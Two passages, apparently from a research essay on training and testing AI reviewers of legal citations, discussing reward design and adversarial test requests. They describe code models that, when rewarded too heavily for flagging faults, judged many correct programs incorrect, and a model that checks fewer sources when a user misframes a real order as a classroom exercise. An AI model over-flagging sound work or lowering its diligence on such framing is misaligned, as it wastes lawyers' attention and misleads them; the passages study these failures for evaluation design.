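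Rewarding doubt too heavily also backfires. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the average reward for reporting a fault at three times the reward for the unchecked verdict, their two code models judged only about half of the correct programs to be correct. A model rewarded too heavily for flagging citations could likewise flag so many sound ones that lawyers stop reading the flags. It would be safer to base the reward mainly on how many false claims the reviewer adopts and how many true ones the draft keeps, and to use different reviewers for training and testing.

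The test can also cover users who misstate their purpose, for example by describing a proposed order with real parties and a real case number as a classroom exercise. If the model opens 16 sources for the honest request and four for this one, a single sentence from the user is enough to make it less careful. Users might also have this effect by accident. The instruction to keep replies short did this in Moon's experiment, so some of the test requests should include harmless instructions about length or tone.
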